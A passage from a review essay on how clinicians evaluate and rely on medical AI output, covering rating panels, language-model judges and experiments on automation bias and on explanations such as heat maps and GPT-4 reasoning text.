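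Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to almost 100% for the statement about trust, and from 43% to 95% for the one about comfort. A larger survey of the same design would still have the main weakness, which is that the protocol mentions neither a wrong prediction nor a rival explanation. The two reports in the paper both explain correct detections in textbook terms, such as a very wide QRS complex, the part of the trace that records the electrical activation of the heart's main pumping chambers.

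In testing, the detector missed about 7.5% of abnormal beats. A report that increased a cardiologist's trust in the detector on those beats would do harm. A good explanation and a persuasive bad one would both increase trust, so the survey can't be used to distinguish them. Khalid and colleagues call the survey formative and say that it does not establish safety or clinical outcomes, but elsewhere in the paper they treat it as confirmation that their reports resolve the black-box problem.

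Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, did give their raters rivals to choose from. They recruited 32 clinicians through a freelance platform, of whom 25 were nurses and three were physicians. The clinicians saw explanations of a model that predicts from the admission note whether a patient will die in hospital. There were four kinds:

- words highlighted by LIME, a method that alters the text and watches how the prediction changes
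- words highlighted by the model's own attention weights, which govern how much each word contributes to its internal calculations
- three similar past patients
- reasons for and against the prediction, written by the language model GPT-4

Fifteen clinicians preferred GPT-4's written reasons, twelve preferred LIME and none preferred the attention highlights. Hou and Wang call the preference for written reasons strong, but a split of 15 to 12 would often occur by chance if the top two were equally popular.

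The favourite explanations came from GPT-4, which received the note and the prediction but had no access to the predictive model. It could therefore give plausible reasons for the prediction but couldn't show how the model had reached it. The attention highlights did come from the model, but 21 clinicians complained that the highlighted words, which included "of" and "with", had little to do with the outcome.

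Attention weights can be a poor guide to what drives a model, so the explanation may be at fault. But if the model did rely on such words, the clinicians had found something important about it, and the survey recorded that finding as a low mark for the explanation method. A panel asked only for its preferences will tend to rate plausible explanations above faithful ones when the two conflict.

The software retrieved similar past patients only if their outcome matched the prediction, so a nurse who sees three similar patients who all died can't know how many equally similar patients went home. Even so, more participants said that similar patients increased their trust than said so of either kind of highlighting.

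Hou and Wang also checked the examples beforehand to make sure that none contained obviously incorrect or irrelevant information. That is reasonable for learning which format clinicians like, but a study of review needs to include such information to see whether reviewers catch it. Each clinician also saw each kind of explanation on only one patient, so it is hard to tell whether a clinician disliked the explanation or was reacting to something odd about the case.

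### When raters see the model's answer first

All these panels showed raters the model's answer without first asking for their own. Raters have to see an explanation to judge it, but seeing it first limits what their approval means. Yeo and colleagues also asked their four specialists to rate the names a language model had given 30 of the patterns. The specialists saw each name beside the measurements and example patients that the language model had used. Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the names were mostly acceptable to people who had already read them. To test whether the names were right, the researchers would have to give other specialists the same data without names and compare what they wrote.

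The order matters more when physicians' answers become reference labels, the "correct" answers that developers use to train or test a model. The earlier example shows the danger of speeding up this work by having annotators correct the model's suggestions. In that example, the AI is right for 80% of patients and the physician for 75%, their errors are unrelated, and a physician who sees the AI's answer first adopts it without further thought for 60% of patients. The table extends the example to several physicians who work separately.

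| | Physicians label alone | Physicians see the AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| One physician's labels are right | 75% | 78% |
| Two physicians agree | 63% | 77% |
| The majority of three is right | 84% | 82% |
| The AI appears right, judged by one physician | 65% | 86% |
| The AI appears right, judged by the majority of three | 71% | 93% |

In the right-hand column, the AI scores 93%, but its true accuracy is still 80%. The score is inflated because the labels now contain many of the AI's own errors. A project manager would see only good news in that column, since each annotator is also slightly more accurate and the annotators agree more often.

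Adding physicians to a panel doesn't correct the mistakes they take from the AI when they see its suggestions first. Three physicians who work alone make different mistakes, and a majority vote cancels many of them. Three who have seen the same suggestion tend to share its mistakes, so their majority vote is less accurate than that of the three who worked alone, even though each of them is individually more accurate. As the panel grows, the AI's apparent accuracy would approach its true accuracy of 80% if the physicians worked alone, but 100% if they saw its answers first.

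The 60% figure is invented, and the real one surely varies with the task and with how rushed the annotators are. A team can estimate the effect in its own project by hiding the model's suggestions for a random share of cases. If physicians agree with the model much more often when they can see its suggestion, the extra agreement comes from the suggestion, and only the labels made without it are suitable for testing the model.

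Help from a model is less worrying when people can check its answer against the source. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* is about predicting type 2 diabetes from clinical notes. The recorded date of diagnosis did not match the first explicit mention in the notes for about 25% of the diabetes patients in one hospital's data and 44% in a public dataset. The researchers had a language model find the earliest mention so they could remove every note written after the diagnosis. A manual check of 150 of the remaining notes found one that should have been removed. The checkers could verify the answer because a note either mentions a diagnosis or doesn't. Physicians can't look up a patient's risk of death, or the main reason for it, in the same way.

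For such questions, it is safer for the physician to judge the patient first, then see the prediction, and then the explanation, with her answers locked at each stage. The endocrinologist in the diabetes study followed a small version of this procedure, but with only one rater, the study can't show how much physicians differ.

The first stage should also ask raters for their reasons. A rater who has already written down the three facts that worry her most about the man on noradrenaline will easily notice that the drug is missing from the model's list when she sees it.

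### When a language model can stand in for the panel

Specialists' time is scarce, so developers increasingly ask a language model to do the rating. The strongest argument for this comes from questions with a known answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer 3,800 fill-in-the-blank flashcards that German medical students use for revision. Ten physicians, who could see the flashcard's own answer, marked the models' answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. All ten marked the answers to a core set of 200 questions, and at least two marked the answers to each of the others. Nine language models then did the same marking.

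The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.61, far higher than any agreement in the panel on intensive-care explanations. The best language model reached 0.69 against the physicians' consensus, close to the 0.71 that physicians reached against their colleagues. The models ran on their lowest reasoning settings, and stronger models have appeared since, so current models may well do better.

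The task was much easier than judging an explanation, though. The answers were short, and every rater compared them with the same key, which must have raised agreement. When the physicians rated a question's difficulty without a key, their agreement was only 0.21 on a related scale. Kappas from different tasks are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that physicians agree much better when they check an answer against a shared standard than when each has to use their own.

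Philipp and colleagues also found two faults in the model judges that a high kappa can conceal. Four of the five models that had answered the questions rated their own answers higher than judges from other model families did. Physicians abstained more often as questions became harder, but seven of the nine models abstained in at most about 0.5% of cases, and two of the strongest never did.

In the intensive-care panel, which had no key, the language-model judge preferred the same text as the specialists overall but agreed with them on individual pairs no better than chance. It preferred the pattern text by 33 to 15 on clinical concepts and by 32 to 18 on next steps, but its average kappa with the specialists was −0.03 for concepts and −0.01 for next steps. It declared no ties on next steps, while the specialists' majority vote produced 18.

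The specialists barely agreed with one another either, so the judge may have been no worse than a fifth specialist would have been. But if physicians have no common view of which explanation is better for a given patient, there is nothing to validate a language model judge against.

A language model can therefore reasonably replace physicians in checking facts, such as whether every value in a text matches the chart, and it can check thousands of texts, which no panel could. It can also help developers discard weak versions of an explanation before physicians see any. Developers should choose a model from a different family than the one that wrote the texts, and should first compare it with several physicians on a sample of the same task. People who work at the bedside should still judge whether an explanation would help someone there.

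### Instructions for the raters

If expert judgement is the standard, the instructions must elicit judgements that others can examine. The most important rule is to ask one question at a time, because a fluent text makes a good overall impression that can influence the ratings of accuracy, usefulness and other qualities. Yeo and colleagues guarded against this by sending their language-model judge each question in a separate request. Human raters need the same safeguard, and they also need to be told whether "faithful" refers to the patient's chart, the analysis or the model.

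The form should offer "cannot tell" as well as "no difference". Without "cannot tell", raters will use "no difference" for both, and nobody can separate the two meanings afterwards. Philipp and colleagues told their physicians to abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently, then took the majority of the remaining votes. This is convenient, but it hides how many physicians abstained. The report should include that number, because if half the panel can't judge an explanation, an ordinary physician on a night shift probably can't either.

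Raters should also agree beforehand on how large a difference has to be before they state a preference. With a few practice cases from outside the study, Rater 1 and Rater 2 would have seen that they were using the form in quite different ways. The practice should cover only how to use the scale, because the point of having several raters is to get independent judgments, and discussing the real cases would prevent that.

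The cases should include some wrong predictions and some explanations taken from other patients, and the raters should not be told which these are. If a panel rates another patient's explanation nearly as highly as the real one, its approval of the real one is weak evidence that it fits the case.

Several raters are necessary, but a majority vote is the wrong way to look for faults. If a fault in an explanation is so subtle that each specialist has a 30% chance of noticing it, at least one of four independent specialists will notice it 76% of the time, but three or more will do so only 8% of the time. A panel that reports only majority verdicts therefore leaves out most of the subtle faults its members notice. Adding raters also increases false alarms. If each specialist wrongly objects to 5% of sound explanations, at least one of the four will object to about 19% of them. A single objection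 should therefore lead to a second look at the case rather than automatic rejection.

Each of the four specialists gave the 30 pattern names an average mark above 4, but six names received a 2 from at least one specialist. The most common complaint was that a name was too specific. For example, "cardiogenic shock" means that the heart is causing the circulation to fail, but the measurements could not distinguish between types of shock, which need different treatments. That objection matters more than the average to a hospital deciding whether to show such names to its staff.

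## Experiments that show physicians wrong AI output

Rating panels don't measure how often physicians catch AI errors. To measure that, researchers have to show physicians wrong output and record what they decide. Such experiments can estimate *c*, a physician's chance of being right when the AI is wrong, and *k*, the chance of being right when the AI is right.

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced some of the largest effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. With each image, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

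| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right (*k*) | Right when it was wrong (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two columns refer to different mammograms, so part of the gap may come from images that the radiologists would have misread without any suggestion. This is unlikely to explain most of a 60-point gap.

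Wrong advice from a person may be just as harmful as wrong advice from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but clinicians were told that some of it came from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate whether or not they were told it came from an AI.

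### The 7% in the pathology experiment

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Each participant judged 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI's estimate. The screen also outlined the cells that the AI had detected and showed example images to explain its reasoning. The AI was a real model, highly accurate on about half the images and often far from the correct percentage on the rest.

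Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the participant switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in 38, or 7% of the 560.

The 7% is a share of all estimates made with the AI, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant had been wrong from the start. Bad advice could not have overturned a correct judgement in either group, so the chance that a wrong output misleads a pathologist must be higher than 7%. If, for example, the AI was on the wrong side of the line in 140 cases and participants working alone had been right in 110 of them (both numbers are invented), they would have given up 38 of 110 correct judgements, or 35%.

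With the AI, participants' mean error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. But whether the laboratory can trust the test depends on which side of a threshold the estimate falls, and among the estimates that crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, more became wrong than became right.

Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. The study can't rule this out, because no pathologist made a second estimate without the AI. A pathologist who estimates 27% one day might estimate 23% two weeks later. If the AI's estimate is also 23% and the correct figure is 27%, the study counts this as a correct judgement overturned. This inconsistency could account for some of the 38 errors and some of the 29 corrections.

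### Ranking outputs by trust

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counted how often physicians trusted wrong outputs and how often they distrusted right ones. Three physicians assessed 315 cases from examinations, textbooks and similar sources, each with an image, and ranked three OpenAI models' answers to each case by how willing they would be to adopt them. The models were o3, an agentic model that can search the literature or run a clinical calculator and shows these steps to the user; o3 with its tools switched off; and the older GPT-4o, which answers directly. The study counted first place as trust and any other place as distrust.

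By this definition, the physicians trusted 23.9% of the agentic model's wrong outputs and 27.4% of those from the version without tools. They distrusted 4.6% of the agentic model's correct outputs, but 52.9% of those from the version without tools.

The ranking method produced some of these errors, because one answer had to come first even if all three were wrong. If both versions of o3 were right, only one could come first, and the other counted as distrusted. Since the physicians generally preferred the agentic version, this rule could explain much of the 52.9%. Random ranking would put any given answer first a third of the time, so the physicians showed some ability to tell the agentic model's right answers from its wrong ones. But they ranked answers instead of treating patients or making diagnoses, and a physician who ranks the least bad of three answers first might not act on it.

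The physicians preferred the agentic model's reasoning to that of the version without tools in 265 of the 315 cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. The agentic model answered only about 110 cases correctly, so in at least about 155 cases the physicians preferred reasoning that had led to a wrong answer. Today's models are far more accurate, but physicians still have to recognise when well-referenced reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

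### How the choice of measure changes the figure

These studies are hard to compare because they measure different things. Suppose that physicians answer a yes-or-no question for each of 500 patients, first alone and then with an AI that answers correctly for 400 of them. Alone, the physicians answer correctly for 300 of those 400 patients and for 70 of the 100 that the AI gets wrong. With the AI, they answer correctly for 350 of the 400 and 49 of the 100. They switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one for 21 patients, and for another 30 they had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its answer.

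The table describes this one set of invented results in six ways. This report has not yet explained where two of the measures come from. Roy and colleagues, who tested AI agents instead of physicians, count only cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people who read X-rays, compares accuracy before and after the AI's feedback.

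| Measure | Calculation | Result | Similar measure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overturned, as a share of all cases | 21 / 500 | 4% | Rosbach and colleagues |
| Correct judgements overturned, as a share of those that the AI contradicted | 21 / 70 | 30% | Roy and colleagues |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 51 / 100 | 51% | Yan and colleagues, using ranks |
| Fall in accuracy when the AI is wrong | 70% − 49% | 21 points | *The impact of AI feedback* |
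| Accuracy with right advice minus accuracy with wrong advice | 87.5% − 49% | 38.5 points | Dratsch and colleagues |
| Change in accuracy over all cases | 79.8% − 74% | +5.8 points | Many evaluations of AI assistance |

The 30% best fits the definition of automation bias, because it includes only cases in which the physician's own judgement was right. The 51% also includes mistakes that the physician would have made anyway, but it better indicates how many of the AI's errors reach patients. The 4% depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. If the AI were wrong about 10 patients instead of 100, it would fall to about 0.4%, even if the physicians were just as easily misled. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% lies within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other specialties, but the agreement means little unless the AI systems were wrong about equally often.

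### Experience, confidence and time pressure

In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, but they still missed more than half. In the X-ray study, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants also relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0, for ignoring the AI's estimate, to 1, for adopting it. A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average score was 0.51. Participants reported their experience in four bands, and the score was 0.06 lower with each step up, so it was 0.18 lower for those with over fifteen years than for those with under five.

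However, lower reliance doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Moving halfway towards an equally good independent estimate is usually sensible, and the score doesn't distinguish moves towards the truth from moves away from it. A separate, more informative analysis covers only the cases in which the AI was further from the truth than the participant's first estimate. In these cases, participants discounted the AI's estimate but still gave it a weight of 0.30 in their final answer, against 0.64 for their own.

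Experts can also reject correct AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looked for signs of cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. When the AI was right, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake.

The most skilled readers' performance may even suffer the most. Roy and colleagues cite Povyakalo and colleagues' analysis of an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The marks raised the share of cancers found by the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating. An average over all readers would hide that loss. A hospital would be unwise to assume that its best specialists need no protection.

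Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale, though this difference was of borderline statistical significance. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured leads people to follow the system. The reverse is just as plausible, since a pathologist who has changed her estimate to match the AI's may feel surer because the two agree. In either case, a physician's confidence after seeing the output is not evidence that she has checked it.

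To test time pressure, Rosbach and colleagues gave participants ten seconds for half of the images. Participants overturned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases each. With the countdown, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and the overturned estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. The rise in reliance supports this, but the difference in error is weaker evidence because it rests on 19 widely scattered estimates in each group. A countdown also does not closely reproduce the pressure of a long list of waiting specimens.

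### Physicians trained to use language models

Training in how language models fail might help physicians resist bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what these models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

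Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

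The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points and first-choice accuracy by about 37 points. The effect may have been larger among physicians who read the errors, because consulting the model was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted it.

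*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's registration, treats a wider gap in scores between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. But the gap combines two effects. Some physicians may have abandoned a correct diagnosis, while others would have missed it alone and didn't get the help that the other group received. Only the first effect is automation bias, and the trial couldn't separate the two because it had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study that included a baseline without AI, in which wrong recommendations reduced healthcare professionals' accuracy below that baseline.

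Nor did the trial include untrained physicians. It can't show whether the course reduced the damage, only that considerable damage remained after it.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether on-screen warnings could help. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of other families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians may have become more vigilant, but the traffic light also gave them new information about which recommendations were wrong. The trial doesn't separate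 these two explanations, or the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

### Outcomes that contradict the AI

Treating physicians eventually see their patients' outcomes, which should teach them when a system is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either group in the second. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group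 from 0 to 100.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "barely sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

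The physicians had all the outcomes they needed to discover that the labels were wrong, but most did not. In the second experiment, they also judged a useless drug to be moderately effective. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public, and medical training evidently did not prevent it.

The physicians made the AI's labels look right by following them. In the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. At the programmed recovery rates, she would then see about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second, which seems to confirm the AI. To find the error, she would have to compare the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients only, which were both about 70%. In the second experiment, a typical physician would have to compare treated patients with untreated ones,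 but she had left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

In the first experiment, this kept some patients from getting an effective drug. The typical physician withheld it from about 13 "barely sensitive" patients, and six or seven more of them would have recovered if they had received it. Physicians had good reason to leave some patients untreated, because judging an unproven drug requires a comparison, but not to leave four times as many untreated in one group as in the other.

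Vinas and colleagues found that neither the physicians' attitudes to AI in general nor how reliable they thought the AI was significantly predicted how often they gave the drug. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. In that experiment, people with more favourable attitudes to AI did correct fewer errors, as did those for whom a correction took extra effort. With only 105 physicians, Vinas and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect of attitude.

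The experiments were also highly artificial. The participants came from an online recruitment platform and reported their own profession. They knew only a patient's label and had no symptoms or test results to check it against, so following it at first was not a mistake. They also didn't know whether anyone had validated the system. Vinas and colleagues suspect that physicians would have taken the outcomes more seriously if they had been told the AI was experimental. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 175 university students acted as clinicians. Warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI on the students, but physicians may respond differently.

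The outcomes also arrived one at a time. A running count of recoveries, split by label and by treatment, could have shown that the labels were meaningless and the drug was useless. Hospitals that want physicians to learn from outcomes would do better to give them such counts than to rely on their memory of individual patients.

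## Experiments that add or vary an explanation

The experiments above show that wrong output misleads physicians, but few of them compared the same output with and without an explanation. Only that comparison can show whether explanations help physicians tell right output from wrong. A helpful explanation would lead physicians to reject more of the wrong predictions but no more of the right ones. Researchers have rarely found this pattern, although some have found that explanations raise average accuracy.

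### Heat maps that exposed the fault

In the best-known test of AI explanations, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants why patients had developed respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. According to McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, each clinician judged two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

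The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for this model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The heat maps were faithful, because the model did rely on age, but they were plainly implausible as evidence of pneumonia, so clinicians should have caught this model if they can use explanations to catch faulty ones.

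| Clinicians' accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heat maps raised it by only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician who sees a bright patch over the collarbone has to realise that the model relied on bone and that the prediction is therefore worthless. The clinician might instead assume that the heat map is a little imprecise and examine the lungs with "pneumonia" already in mind.

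Other experiments with heat maps have also been disappointing. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The improvement from adding the heat map was not significant, and 31% of the changes that the heat maps prompted were wrong. In another experiment, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical information.

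*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for an AI's readings of chest X-rays. When the AI was right, physicians were right about 93% of the time if it marked the relevant area and about 85% if it showed similar images from other patients. With either kind, they were right only about a quarter of the time when the AI was wrong.

### Accurate text that supports a wrong answer

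Text is easier to understand than a heat map, but it can also be more persuasive. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each. The participants had learned to read such images but were not radiologists. For each image, an AI that was right 70% of the time suggested one finding, such as pneumonia. Each participant saw 20 suggestions with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a short text and 20 with both.

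Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 6.2 points lower with text alone than with a heat map, and 7.3 points lower than with both together.

Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how much correct information each explanation contained. Correct information helped participants only when the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong but the text was fairly accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. A text can correctly describe a shadow in the lower lung and still attribute it to the wrong disease, so a reader who checks only the description will miss the error. Poor explanations, especially poor heat maps, helped participants spot wrong suggestions but also made them doubt right ones.

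Participants nevertheless ranked text first. They also judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier had made all the suggestions.

### Where a 12-point gain came from

A more recent experiment with radiologists seems much more favourable to text explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists the same 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The short answer averaged 63 words and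 sometimes included a brief rationale. The other two formats averaged about 200 words.

| Output | AI right | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

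The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation itself contained errors.

Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who read the short answer (0.3 to 14.2). The two groups followed wrong advice about equally often, so most of the gain must have come from something other than correcting the AI's errors. Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct those errors.

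The paper's percentages and group sizes show where the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases and radiologists accepted about 92.4% of its right answers. By accepting them, they reached the correct diagnosis in 73.9% of all cases. With the short answer, GPT-4 was right in 75% of cases and radiologists accepted about 88.9% of its right answers, which makes 66.7%. The 7.2-point gap accounts for the whole reported advantage. About 4.4 points arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and the other 2.8 because radiologists accepted more of its right answers.

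Corrected errors made up about the same share of all cases in both groups. The AI was wrong about four cases with step-by-step reasoning and five in the other format, so *c* may have been slightly higher with step-by-step reasoning. With so few errors, a small difference could easily come from the cases themselves.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than the short answer in a statistical model that allowed for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right (p = 0.016). This fits the finding that radiologists accepted more right answers. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. Accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the short answer and 95.8% with the list. The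 researchers rightly note that this analysis leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference, but those are also the cases in which some radiologists received better advice than others.

Another analysis adjusted for the time radiologists took, the length of the AI's text and the length of the radiologists' answers. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over no AI shrank from 12.2 points to 4.6, and its advantage over the short answer shrank from 7.2 to 2.5. These adjusted figures may understate what the reasoning contributed. An explanation could help by giving a radiologist more to read and keeping her on the case longer, and the adjustment removes that part of its effect. The analysis leaves open whether the quality of the reasoning mattered or whether any 190-word text would have worked as well.

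If clinicians do as well with a sham explanation as with the real one, they are not using the explanation's content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, which developed an insulin-dosing model, used sham explanations in ten cases. It shuffled the model's factors and contributions into random pairs, and experts made sure that none matched a rare but plausible clinical situation. Clinicians then chose a dose while seeing the AI's suggestion and the sham explanation, without knowing it was a sham.

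Another plausible remedy is to give physicians the reasons for alternative diagnoses, which a one-sided explanation leaves out, but this may not work. The list of five diagnoses included those reasons, yet radiologists usually adopted its first diagnosis even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, which discourages radiologists from thinking of others. That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was second on the list. Radiologists may also have been persuaded by the ranking. However, the wrong diagnoses occurred in different cases for each format, so some of the list's errors may simply have been harder to recognise.

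The radiologists rated all three kinds of output as similarly helpful, so a panel that only rated the outputs would have missed both the advantage of the step-by-step format and the risk of the list.

### Physicians with little to lose

Primary care physicians in a study of skin disease seemed to resist wrong advice whatever the explanation. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 of them to diagnose 12 photographs each. The AI diagnosed 79% of the photographs correctly on average. All physicians saw its prediction and confidence. Depending on their group, they also got a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, a text by a version of GPT-4 that can read images, or no explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* dates the final version, in *Nature Medicine*, to August 2026.

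The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and this rose by about 21.5 percentage points with AI. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise instead of the wrong advice.

But if physicians are right 11.5% of the time, their accuracy can fall by at most 11.5 percentage points. It probably had even less room to fall on the photographs that the AI got wrong, if those were harder than the rest. A wrong prediction could still have led a physician to replace one wrong diagnosis with a more dangerous one, which would not have changed accuracy.

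The same research included 623 members of the public, who only had to tell melanoma from a harmless mole and were right 69.7% of the time without AI. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 points with text added. Part of the contrast with the physicians must come from the two groups' different accuracy without AI.

Zewe's article for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's view that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their own training. In this experiment, however, their own diagnosis was wrong almost nine times out of ten, so for most photographs they could not have used their training to judge whether the AI was right.

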